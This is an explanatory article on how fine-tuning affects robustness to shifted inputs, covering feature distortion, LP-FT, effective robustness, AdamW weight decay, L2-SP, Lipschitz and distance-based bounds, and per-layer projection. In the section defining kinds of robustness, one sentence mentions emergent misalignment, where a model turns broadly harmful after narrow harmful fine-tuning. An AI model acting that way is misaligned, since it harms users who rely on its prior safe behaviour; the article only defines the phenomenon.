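# Weight decay, low-rank adapters and robustness to shifted inputs

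## Fine-tuning, distribution shift and how robustness is measured

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. The weights are arranged in layers, each of which multiplies a vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The vector a model computes for an input at a given layer is its representation of that input, often called features in work on image models. The last layer, called the output layer or head, turns the final representation into an answer, such as a score for each of ten kinds of object or a probability for each possible next word.

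Training sets a model's weights using a loss function, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are on some examples. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the training program moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this many thousands of times. Pretraining does this on a very large and varied collection of data. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, written θ0, and trains the model further on new, usually narrower data.

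Fine-tuning usually improves a model on the narrow data it is trained on, but can make it worse on inputs that differ from that data. Some remedies limit how far, or in what way, the weights can move from their original values θ0. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly towards zero at each step, other penalties grow with distance from θ0, and low-rank adapters such as LoRA freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. Whether these methods make a model more robust depends a good deal on how robustness is defined.

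### Four things called robustness

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it is tested or used on. Accuracy on the fine-tuning distribution is called in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and accuracy on a shifted distribution is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The gap between the two can be large even when the shift looks harmless. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. The network classifies 98% of new CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but only 82% of pictures from STL, a separate collection of much the same kinds of object.

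Robustness most often means accuracy under shifts that nobody designed against the particular model, such as sketches in place of photographs, satellite images from another continent, or pictures with blur or fog. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran 204 image classifiers in 213 test conditions and separated natural shifts (unmodified images from a different source) from synthetic ones (existing images with additions such as noise or simulated weather). Robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over to natural shifts weakly or not at all, so a good score on artificially corrupted photographs is poor evidence of robustness to photographs from a new source.

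Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered. A standard attack, projected gradient descent, changes an image's pixels in small steps that raise the model's loss, while keeping the total change too small for a person to notice.

Retention of earlier abilities is a separate question, because the test inputs come from old tasks rather than variants of the new one. Losing these abilities is called forgetting. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) tests retention by running models fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, on other datasets with no further training.

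Finally, robustness can mean that a model's behaviour outside the fine-tuned domain stays the same. A language model fine-tuned to write contracts should answer questions about cooking, or refuse dangerous requests, just as it did before. A model could keep all its scores on old tests and still change its tone, its refusals or the advice it gives. The extreme case is emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

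A method can improve one kind of robustness while leaving another unchanged or making it worse. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned an image model in seven ways and tested it repeatedly during training. With several of the methods, on a dataset of 256 object classes, ordinary accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps, while accuracy on attacked images climbed to about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10% by the end. OOD accuracy, measured on a separate dataset, rose with ID accuracy and then levelled off, so stopping training at the best OOD score would have sacrificed much of the adversarial robustness. Kinds of robustness also differed in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025). Across its fully fine-tuned models, accuracy on clean images correlated most with robustness to common corruptions and least with robustness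 to one class of adversarial perturbation.

### Feature distortion

Most later work starts from the explanation Kumar and colleagues gave in 2022 for why fine-tuning can hurt OOD accuracy. It concerns a common situation in image classification, where the engineer replaces the output layer with a new one that has random weights, then trains the whole network together. The alternative is linear probing, which freezes the features and trains only the new output layer.

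Their argument uses a model simple enough to analyse. Let the prediction be f(x) = vᵀBx, where the matrix B (the pretrained part) turns an input x into features and the vector v is the head. For one training example with correct answer y and squared loss, the gradient with respect to B is

2 (vᵀBx − y) · v xᵀ.

The size of the update grows with the error, and a random head makes large errors, so the features get large updates early on, while the head is still far from useful. The update also always has xᵀ as a factor. If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then xᵀu = 0 and Bu never changes. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features for inputs like the training data but not for the rest, while the head adapts to the changed features. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

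An invented example shows the damage. Inputs have two coordinates, the right answer is x₁ + x₂, and every training input has x₂ = 0. Suppose pretraining has already found the ideal feature, 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂, and only its scale is missing. Linear probing learns a scale of 1.41 and is then correct everywhere. Fine-tuning with the head initialized at zero changes the scale and the x₁ coefficient together. With very small steps, it ends at a scale of 0.88 and the feature 1.13x₁ + 0.71x₂. Multiplying the scale by the x₁ coefficient gives the correct value of 1, so the training error is zero, but the same product for x₂ is 0.62 instead of 1. Stopping early does not help, because the scale rises from 0 to 0.88 and never reaches the 1.41 required for x₂.

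The general theorem likewise gives a lower bound on the OOD error of fine-tuning throughout training, given good pretrained features and test inputs that lie partly outside the span of the training data. Another result shows that when the pretrained features are slightly wrong, no head on top of them fits the training data exactly, and fine-tuning achieves lower ID error because it can correct the features.

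Real networks behaved much as the linear one did. Over ten distribution shifts, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy in-distribution and 59.3% out-of-distribution, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. Linear probing was more accurate on eight of the ten shifted test sets, and the other two were built to resemble the training data closely. Its advantage also depended on the quality of the pretrained model. With a weaker one, fine-tuning was more accurate on shifted animal photographs, 71% to 66%.

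The direct measurements of the features are more mixed than the accuracies. On one dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The ID features moved farther, as predicted, but the OOD features moved almost as far, whereas in the linear model features outside the training span do not move at all. On the satellite images, the OOD features moved farther than the ID features.

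If the problem is a bad initial head, one remedy is to train the head first and then the whole network, a method known as LP-FT. In the small case above, full training then starts with the head at 1.41, where the error is already zero, so the weights don't change. LP-FT averaged 85.7% ID and 68.9% OOD, both higher than training only the head or fine-tuning from the start. On the animal photographs, it moved the features nearly twenty times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. On that dataset alone, Kumar and colleagues also tried penalizing the distance between the current and pretrained feature weights. The penalty raised OOD accuracy from 77.7% to 80.0% without lowering ID accuracy, while LP-FT reached 82.6% OOD.

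### How LP-FT has fared

LP-FT is best understood as an older idea that was right for a particular setting. Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) report the clearest contrary results in *FRAMES-VQA*, a benchmark in which models answer questions about pictures. They fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B and LLaVA-7B, two models that generate text from images and text, and tested them on nine shifted datasets.

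| Experiment (ID / OOD accuracy, %) | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, image classifiers | 85.1 / 59.3 | 82.9 / 66.2 | 85.7 / 68.9 |
| Huang and colleagues, PaliGemma with LoRA | 86.3 / 62.6 | 78.2 / 55.0 | 86.0 / 59.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, PaliGemma, all weights, 10% of the data | 95.8 / 49.3 | 86.8 / 47.8 | 94.4 / 45.1 |
| Huang and colleagues, LLaVA with LoRA, 10% of the data | 72.5 / 49.6 | not reported | 53.0 / 21.6 |

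Here LP-FT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both measures every time. Ordinary fine-tuning also did not reduce OOD accuracy below the 37.2% that PaliGemma scored on the shifted sets before any fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the model keeps its structure and training objective, whereas an image classifier gets a new head and a new loss. That seems the most likely explanation, because the 2022 argument depends on an untrained output layer, and a model that writes text normally keeps the one it has.

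Li and colleagues' results on DomainNet reverse the older ranking of linear probing and full fine-tuning, but the two results are compatible because the models were pretrained on different data. DomainNet contains the same kinds of object as photographs, sketches, clip art and other styles. Linear probing had the lowest OOD accuracy of Li and colleagues' seven methods (61%) and full fine-tuning the highest (73%), whereas Kumar and colleagues had found 79.7% for linear probing and 55.5% for fine-tuning on a version of the same dataset. Kumar and colleagues' model had pretrained on a huge variety of web images, and Li and colleagues' model on ImageNet photographs. Kumar and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that ImageNet pretraining gives poor features for DomainNet and that linear probing might well do worse than fine-tuning there. The better method therefore depends on whether the pretrained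 features are good, which is hard for a practitioner to check beforehand.

Other follow-ups narrow the claim further. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) found LP-FT hard to beat where the new task needs little change to the features. Training on deliberately harder images brought further gains without reducing distortion, so distortion cannot be the only factor. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) calls LP-FT "generally ineffective" in most of its scenarios, which have little training data. By contrast, *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) found an advantage for LP-FT when many users each adapt a shared model to their own data. Full fine-tuning shifted the features and lost accuracy on other users' data, while LP-FT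 kept more of that accuracy at the same loss on the user's own data. *FACT* (2026) still uses the linear argument to justify preferring linear probing when labelled examples are few and specially selected, but acknowledges that the argument is a simplification.

### Reading a trade-off

All these comparisons use two numbers per model, which can be misread in several ways. Taori and colleagues give a simple example in which one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate under shift, but it is also more accurate on the standard test, and its accuracy drops by 14 points under shift, compared with 5 for the first.

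Their remedy is effective robustness, the OOD accuracy a model has beyond what its ID accuracy predicts. They plot ordinary models with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other, rescale both axes with the logit function ln(a/(1 − a)), and fit a straight line. If β(a) is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for ID accuracy a, the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

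An ordinary model has ρ near zero. Kumar and colleagues made a related check on LP-FT by comparing it with fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at the point in training where both had 97.2% ID accuracy. LP-FT scored 90.2% on the shifted set and fine-tuning scored 81.8%, so better ID accuracy cannot account for the gain.

A method can reach a high ρ by sharply lowering ID accuracy, so a high ρ alone does not show that the method is good. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes. On one test built from neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. They were less accurate under the shift than the models they came from, but more accurate than their low ID accuracy predicted. Effective robustness is also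 usually measured against a single ID test set, but models with different training data do not share one, a problem that *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses.

The Pareto frontier is the set of results for which no other run is better on both measures, and finding it requires no fitted line. It is especially important for methods that limit weight changes, since nearly all of them have a setting (a penalty strength, a rank, a learning rate) that trades one measure against the other. The following example uses two invented methods, each at three strengths.

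| Strength | Method A, ID / OOD (%) | Method B, ID / OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90 / 62 | 89 / 60 |
| Medium | 88 / 68 | 86 / 66 |
| Strong | 85 / 71 | 83 / 69 |

A beats B on both ID accuracy and robustness at every setting, and the frontier consists only of A's three runs. But someone who tests only A at weak and B at medium will report that B is four points more robust, with modestly lower ID accuracy. B's apparent advantage in that comparison comes from the difference in settings.

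Li and colleagues compare fine-tuning methods by the area under each method's frontier of accuracy against adversarial robustness. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the area for full fine-tuning was 19.2% below average, while the area for Compacter, which trains small inserted modules, was 34.6% above average. Full fine-tuning nevertheless had the best out-of-distribution accuracy in their study.

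The rule for choosing settings can change which method does better. On the satellite images, when Kumar and colleagues chose each method's settings by ID accuracy, linear probing beat fine-tuning on the other continents by 36.6% to 32.0%. When they chose by accuracy on those continents instead, fine-tuning led by 40.2% to 37.1%, with wide error bars. The ID-based comparison is more realistic, because people deploying a model usually have no labelled data from the shift to choose with. But its result still depends as much on the rule for choosing settings as on the methods.

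## How weight decay and distance penalties work

Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whatever values they had before fine-tuning. It is much older and more common than the distance penalty that Kumar and colleagues tried on animal photographs, and most training software applies it by default or with a single setting. The two penalties have nearly the same formula but affect a pretrained model quite differently, because the distance penalty pulls the weights towards their pretrained values.

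### The L2 penalty and AdamW

An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights and λ sets the strength. The gradient of this extra term is λθ. If g is the gradient of the original loss and η is the learning rate (the step size), a plain gradient step becomes

θ ← θ − η(g + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg.

At each step, weight decay multiplies the weights by a number slightly below one and then applies the usual update. L2 regularization instead adds a penalty to the loss based on the squared size of the weights. Under plain gradient descent the two methods give identical weights, and for years people used the names interchangeably.

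Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out that the two come apart under Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each weight separately. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It then moves the weight by η·m/√v, leaving aside some small corrections. A weight with large gradients therefore moves about as fast as one with small gradients. When the loss includes an L2 penalty, λθ enters both averages, and Adam divides it by √v along with everything else. Loshchilov and Hutter's alternative, AdamW, keeps the decay outside the division:

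θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η·m/√v,

where m and v now average only the gradient of the original loss.

Suppose two weights both equal 1, their gradients have typical sizes of 1 and 0.01, and λ is 0.001. If the penalty is added to the loss that Adam minimizes, decay shrinks the first weight by about 0.001η per step and the second by about 0.1η, a hundred times as much. AdamW's decay shrinks both by 0.001η.

Adam with an L2 penalty and AdamW differ most on a weight that the new data do not use, which in fine-tuning may well hold something the model learned in pretraining. The only gradient on that weight is λθ. Adam divides this gradient by its own typical size, so the weight shrinks by nearly η per step, almost regardless of λ. With η = 0.00002, a weight of 0.1 gets close to zero within 10,000 steps. AdamW with λ = 0.1 multiplies the same weight by 0.999998 at each step, so after 10,000 steps it is still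 0.098.

Those AdamW settings are realistic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical decay for language models. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Tian, Huang and Kira, 2024) used this learning rate and decay to fine-tune an image model. So decay in a short AdamW run probably neither harms nor helps pretrained weights much.

Papers and libraries also define the coefficient λ differently. Loshchilov and Hutter wrote the shrinking factor as 1 − λ, independent of the base learning rate. PyTorch multiplies λ by the learning rate, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) follows the same convention. Under that convention, cutting the learning rate tenfold for fine-tuning also cuts the decay tenfold.

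For training from scratch, the evidence for decoupling is good. Loshchilov and Hutter trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and a shrunken version of ImageNet, and report a 15% relative improvement in test error over Adam with an L2 penalty. On CIFAR-10, AdamW did better under each of three learning-rate schedules, and the best decay depended less on the learning rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, also found that decay beat the L2 penalty wherever the two differ. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) suggests one theoretical reason. In the simplified network it analyses, unless Adam's L2 coefficient is very small, the penalty swamps the gradient and training stalls near its starting point, while AdamW can use a much larger coefficient. The accuracy gains in these experiments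 were all on test images from the training distribution, so they don't show whether decoupling helps on shifted inputs.

### Decay on normalized layers

Many networks contain normalization steps, which make the effect of decay harder to interpret. Batch normalization, common in image networks, takes each unit's values over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Layer normalization does the same across the units of a layer for a single input. If a layer feeds straight into such a step, halving all its weights halves both its outputs and their standard deviation. The division cancels the change, so the network computes the same function. A penalty on the size of those weights therefore cannot make the function simpler.

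Van Laarhoven (2017) showed in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that weight decay changes how fast a normalized layer learns. Halving the layer's weights doesn't change the loss, but it doubles the gradient. The next step is twice as long and the weights are half as long, so the weights move four times as far relative to their length. Under plain gradient descent, the effective learning rate is therefore η/‖w‖², where w is the layer's weight vector. Under Adam, which largely fixes the length of the step, it is η/‖w‖. Weight decay raises the effective learning rate by keeping ‖w‖ small.

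Van Laarhoven checked this with a small batch-normalized network on CIFAR-10. Test error stayed roughly constant across combinations of η and λ that give the same effective learning rate. When he rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step, λ had almost no effect, except at very large values.

Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly. On a dataset of 100 object classes, weight decay raised the accuracy of a 32-layer network trained with plain gradient steps from 73.6% to 77.7%. They then trained the same network without decay, but after each pass through the data they rescaled the weights of every normalized layer to the length they had in the run with decay. This rescaling doesn't change the network's predictions, so it reproduces only decay's effect on the effective learning rate. It closed almost the whole gap, which means nearly all the benefit of decay came from that effect.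 Adding ordinary decay on the unnormalized output layer closed the rest.

Later work describes the same effect as a balance in which gradient steps tend to lengthen the weights and decay shortens them, until the two cancel. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) gives the resulting length under AdamW as roughly √(KC·η/λ) for a matrix with K rows and C columns. Each update then changes the matrix by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ), so λ works as a second learning rate. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), decoupled decay also leads all normalized layers to change at the same relative rate, while an L2 penalty inside Adam makes their rates unequal.

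Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* that weight decay also affects the shape of the loss. In small image networks trained from scratch, decay slowed the rise in sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights. In fully connected networks, enough decay made sharpness settle far below the level the usual formula predicts, at about 80 instead of 99.98 in one run. Convolutional networks showed smaller oscillations but no such drop, so even this effect depends on the architecture.

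Fine-tuning rarely lasts long enough for the balance to form. Decay acts over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 500,000 steps at a learning rate η of 0.00002 and a decay λ of 0.1. If robustness changes after the decay is raised in a normalized network, a changed effective learning rate is a more likely explanation than the network having learned a simpler function.

### Pulling towards the pretrained weights

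Zero is an odd target for a model that starts from useful weights. L2-SP, where SP stands for starting point, replaces it with θ0. The penalty is

(λ/2)‖θ − θ0‖²,

and its gradient is λ(θ − θ0), which vanishes at the start of fine-tuning and grows with the deviation. If a new output layer has no pretrained counterpart, that layer gets an ordinary L2 penalty with its own coefficient.

Under Adam, the question of where to put the penalty comes up again. Tian and colleagues use a decoupled form. Adam first takes its usual step to a point θ̃, and the optimizer then sets

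θ ← θ̃ − ηλ(θ̃ − θ0).

The result lies on the line between θ̃ and θ0. If ηλ = 0 the weights stay at θ̃, and if ηλ = 1 they return to their pretrained values. With θ0 = 0 the formula is ordinary weight decay, apart from a tiny reduction in the learning rate. Ordinary weight decay on LoRA's added weights shrinks them towards zero, so it already pulls the model towards its pretrained state.

The difference between the two targets is clearest where the new data have little to teach. Near its minimum the loss is roughly a bowl, steep in some directions and flat in others. Let h be the curvature in one direction, a the weight value that minimizes the fine-tuning loss in that direction, and a₀ the pretrained value. The penalized minimum is then

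- with an L2 penalty, h·a/(h + λ)
- with L2-SP, (h·a + λ·a₀)/(h + λ).

In steep directions, where h is much larger than λ, the weights end up near a under both penalties. In a completely flat direction, h is zero, so L2-SP keeps the pretrained value while the L2 penalty shrinks it to zero. The fine-tuning data cannot correct a mistake in a flat direction, and shifted inputs may depend on that direction. The L2 penalty acts gradually, so a short AdamW run removes only a small part of the pretrained value.

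L2-SP also penalizes changes in the direction of a normalized layer's weights, which weight decay does not. Shrinking the weights can make an L2 penalty arbitrarily small without changing the layer's function. But if fine-tuning has turned the weights by an angle φ (less than a right angle) from their pretrained direction, rescaling can reduce their squared distance from the pretrained weights w₀ only to ‖w₀‖²·sin²φ, and reducing it further requires turning them back toward w₀.

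In *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) proposed L2-SP as a standard baseline for fine-tuning image networks. They pretrained a network on ImageNet or on Places 365, a collection of scenes, and fine-tuned it on smaller datasets with either weight decay or L2-SP. They then put the original output layer back and tested the network on the original task without retraining. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was 76.7% on ImageNet and 54.7% on Places 365.

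| Fine-tuning data | New task, L2 (%) | New task, L2-SP (%) | Points lost on old task, L2 | Points lost on old task, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6 | 84.2 | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Caltech objects, 30 images per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Caltech objects, 60 images per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 |

L2-SP was better on both counts every time, and its advantage on the Caltech objects shrank when the training data doubled, as one would expect if the pretrained weights make up for missing data. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine also measured how well each unit's activations on the dog photographs before fine-tuning predicted its activations afterwards. With L2-SP, the R² (the share of variance explained) was close to 1 in the first layers and still about 0.6 in the deepest, while with L2 it fell quite low. Freezing the first layers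 helped the L2 runs considerably, but the best frozen network still did worse than plain L2-SP. The L2-SP penalty added less than 1% to the arithmetic of a training step.

These results cover new tasks and forgetting, and none of the tests used a shifted version of the fine-tuning data. Comparing L2 with L2-SP also cannot separate the harm of pulling weights towards zero from the benefit of pulling them towards θ0. The learning rates, between 0.005 and 0.02, were at least 250 times the one in the AdamW example above, so the same coefficient would shrink the weights far faster.

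*Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil, 2020) supplies part of the missing comparison by testing L2-SP against fine-tuning with no special regularization. L2-SP did better on all seven datasets with both networks tested. With the larger network, it raised accuracy from 51.8% to 60.2% on aircraft types and from 84.2% to 86.2% on pet breeds. So the pull towards θ0 helps by itself, at least with these older networks. However, label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less confident answers and puts no limit on the weights, had a better average rank than L2-SP with the larger network and a worse one with the smaller network.

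L2-SP has a much weaker record on shifted inputs with current pretrained models. Tian and colleagues tested it at a range of strengths on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, and found almost no OOD gain at any of them. The 2018 experiments showed that θ0 is a better target than zero, but not that a uniform pull towards it is enough.

### From small weights to robustness

Another argument for limiting the weights is that if they are small, or have moved little, a small change to the input should not change the output much. Tian and colleagues make a version of this argument when they write that large deviations give a large Lipschitz constant and hence worse robustness.

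A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. Many of the simple nonlinear functions between layers have K = 1. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is one of them. A matrix W has K equal to its spectral norm, written ‖W‖₂, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. In a plain chain of L layers each stretch acts on the result of the one before, so for any two inputs x and x′

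‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖W_L‖₂ × … × ‖W₁‖₂ × ‖x − x′‖.

In an invented two-layer network, the first layer multiplies coordinate one by 3 and coordinate two by 1, then applies ReLU, and the second layer outputs twice coordinate two. The spectral norms are 3 and 2, so the bound is their product, 6, which means an input change of length 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.6. The true maximum is 0.2, because the second layer ignores coordinate one, which the first layer stretches most. Multiplying the norms assumes that each layer's worst direction lines up with the next layer's, and the resulting overestimate can become enormous over dozens of layers.

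Shrinking the weights lowers the bound but does not necessarily improve robustness in proportion. If the classifier has no added constants and decay shrinks both layers by 10%, the bound falls from 6 to 4.86, and all the outputs fall by the same 19%. The classifier picks the class with the largest score, so shrinking every score equally changes neither the choice nor the smallest perturbation that would flip it. A lower Lipschitz constant helps only if the gap between the top two scores does not shrink along with it.

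A large deviation from the initial weights does not necessarily make a model more sensitive to changes in its input. The inequality ‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖W₀‖₂ + ‖W − W₀‖₂ shows only that a small deviation limits how much the norm can grow. For example, setting every weight to zero is a large deviation, but the resulting model has a Lipschitz constant of zero. Tian and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong mathematically, though deviation and sensitivity may still be correlated in practice.

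There is some direct evidence that decay can reduce sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues used K-FAC, an optimizer that accounts for the curvature of the loss. They proved that, for a linear network and one version of K-FAC, decay amounts to a penalty on the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that gives the output's sensitivity to each part of the input. Decay with K-FAC also made the Jacobian considerably smaller in nonlinear classifiers. In a network without normalization, decay with K-FAC raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.9% to 89.8%, while decay with Adam raised it only from 83.2% to 84.1%. However, few people fine-tune with K-FAC, and the gain is again in ordinary accuracy.

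Even a tight version of the bound could describe robustness only to small perturbations, such as faint noise or an attacker's tiny pixel changes. A photograph and a sketch of the same dog differ in nearly every pixel. If they are a distance of 50 apart, the two-layer bound allows the output to change by up to 300, which is too loose to rule out any prediction.

A different inequality fits the problem of new domains better. It compares the fine-tuned model f with the pretrained model f₀ on the same input. For two layers with ReLU between them and no added constants,

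‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖ ≤ (‖W₂ − W₂⁰‖₂·‖W₁‖₂ + ‖W₂⁰‖₂·‖W₁ − W₁⁰‖₂)·‖x‖,

where W₁⁰ and W₂⁰ are the pretrained matrices. If fine-tuning moves each matrix in the invented case by at most 0.1, the output moves by at most (0.1 × 3.1 + 2 × 0.1)‖x‖, or 0.51‖x‖. This holds for every x, sketches included. It too is loose, and it promises only that the fine-tuned model will resemble the pretrained one. That is worth having when the pretrained model was good on the new domain. For a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs and tested on the drawings in DomainNet, it could mean preserving poor features.

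### A generalization bound based on distance

Gouk and colleagues turned the intuition about distance into a theorem about test error. They measure each weight matrix by its largest absolute row sum, meaning that one adds up the sizes of the entries in each row and takes the largest total. Suppose that for every layer j the pretrained and fine-tuned matrices both have norm at most B_j, and that the distance between them is at most D_j. The activations must be 1-Lipschitz and the pretrained weights must not depend on the fine-tuning data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on new examples is at most the average training loss plus

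4·√(log 2d)·c·ρ·C·[Σ D_j/B_j]·[Π 2B_j]/√m + 3·√(log(2/δ)/(2m)).

Here m is the number of training examples, d the number of input coordinates, C the largest size of any coordinate, and c the number of classes. The loss takes values between 0 and 1, and ρ is its Lipschitz constant. The sum and the product run over the layers. Pretraining largely determines the product, since the norms of the fine-tuned matrices stay close to their starting values. Fine-tuning controls the sum, and halving every D_j halves the first term. The number of weights does not appear directly, so a very large model can in principle have a small bound if fine-tuning changes its weights little.

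As an invented example, suppose two layers have norm limits of 3 and 2, and each moves by at most 0.1. The sum is 0.1/3 + 0.1/2, or about 0.083, the product is 6 × 4 = 24, and multiplying the two gives 2. With 784 input pixels of size at most 1, ten classes, ρ = 1 and 10,000 examples, the first term is about 2.2. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. The bound is even looser for deeper networks, because each extra layer multiplies the product by another 2B_j.

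Gouk and colleagues tested their bounds on a small network trained to read handwritten digits and found them too loose to choose between models or guarantee test performance. The row-sum version was orders of magnitude tighter than two alternatives. The researchers offer the theorem mainly as a guide to which distance to limit.

The theorem had mixed success as a guide. The row-sum distance did worse on average as a penalty than L2-SP's Euclidean distance, and on butterflies and flowers it was no better than using no penalty. It did best as a hard limit on each layer. The paper's explanation is that the theorem assumes a fixed maximum distance, which a penalty does not enforce. That seems reasonable, since hard limits also did better than penalties when both used the Euclidean distance, by 69.6% to 60.2% on the aircraft.

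The theorem also assumes that the new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so it applies only to ID accuracy. It does not cover shifted inputs such as satellite images from a continent absent from the training data. People who cite it in support of OOD robustness are relying on the general idea that small changes are safe.

### Distance and direction

An invented example with two weights, not taken from any of the papers above, shows where that idea fails. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its pretrained weights are w₀ = (1, 1). Fine-tuning uses a single input, (2, 1), with target 4, for which the pretrained model predicts 3. The shifted input is (0, 1). Its correct output is 1 both before and after fine-tuning, and the pretrained model already predicts 1. The loss is half the squared error, and each penalty has λ = 5.

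| Model | Weights | Distance from w₀ | Prediction for (2, 1), target 4 | Prediction for (0, 1), target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | (1, 1) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Smallest update that fits | (1.4, 1.2) | 0.45 | 4 | 1.2 |
| L2-SP | (1.2, 1.1) | 0.22 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| L2 penalty | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.63 | 2 | 0.4 |
| First weight only | (1.5, 1) | 0.50 | 4 | 1 |

Gradient descent without a penalty reaches the solution in the second row. As in Kumar and colleagues' linear model, it can move the weights only along the direction of the training input, and (0.4, 0.2) is the multiple of that input that fits the training data. This raises w₂, which should have stayed unchanged for the shifted input, so the error on that input is 0.2.

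L2-SP shrinks this update by half to (0.2, 0.1). The shifted error falls to 0.1, but half of the original training error remains. Changing the penalty strength λ lowers one error only by raising the other. The training error is λ/(5 + λ) and the shifted error is 1/(5 + λ), so λ = 20 gives 0.8 and 0.04. Training to the minimum with the L2 penalty gives a training error of 2 and a shifted error of 0.6, both worse than the pretrained model's. It also erases the part of w₀ that the training example does not constrain.

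The direction of an update matters as well as its length. The update (0.5, 0) is longer than (0.4, 0.2), yet it fits the training example perfectly and leaves the shifted answer unchanged. No value of λ in L2-SP produces this update, which gives a better combination of training and shifted error than any L2-SP run. Ranking models by deviation would still place it behind the unpenalized one.

The training example doesn't show that (0.5, 0) is the better choice. If the shifted input were (1, 0) and the right answer stayed at 1, this update would give an error of 0.5, while the smallest update would give an error of 0.4. Choosing the direction of the update requires some knowledge of which inputs the model should still handle.

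The old data is one source of such knowledge. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine also tested a version of L2-SP that multiplies each weight's squared deviation by its Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly the weight affects the model's predictions on the original task. They took the idea from elastic weight consolidation, a method for learning tasks one after another. In the two-weight model, if the old inputs all look like (0, 1), the first weight has no effect on the predictions for them and can change without penalty, so training with this penalty gives (0.5, 0) at any strength. In their real networks, accuracy on the new tasks was about the same as with L2-SP, and the loss of accuracy on the old tasks was only 0.4 to 0.6 points smaller.

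## Selective penalties, projection and weight averaging

L2-SP penalizes every weight equally, whereas limits that differ between layers can also control which parts of the network move. If the two weights in the earlier example were separate layers, a limit of zero on the second and a loose limit on the first would lead training to the update (0.5, 0). It is hard to decide which layers to restrict when the training data contain no shifted inputs.

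TPGM, FTP and Selective Projection Decay decide this automatically, using gradients from ordinary training or validation data. Junjiao Tian and Zsolt Kira worked on all three. WiSE-FT leaves training unchanged and averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones afterwards.

### A radius for each layer

TPGM and FTP replace the penalty with a hard limit, a ball of radius γ around θ0. The optimizer first takes its usual step to a point θ̃. If that point lies outside the ball, projection moves it back along the straight line towards θ0 until it reaches the surface:

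θ ← θ0 + min(1, γ/‖θ̃ − θ0‖)·(θ̃ − θ0).

With γ = 0.3, a deviation of 0.2 stays unchanged and a deviation of 0.6 shrinks to 0.3, whereas L2-SP would penalize both.

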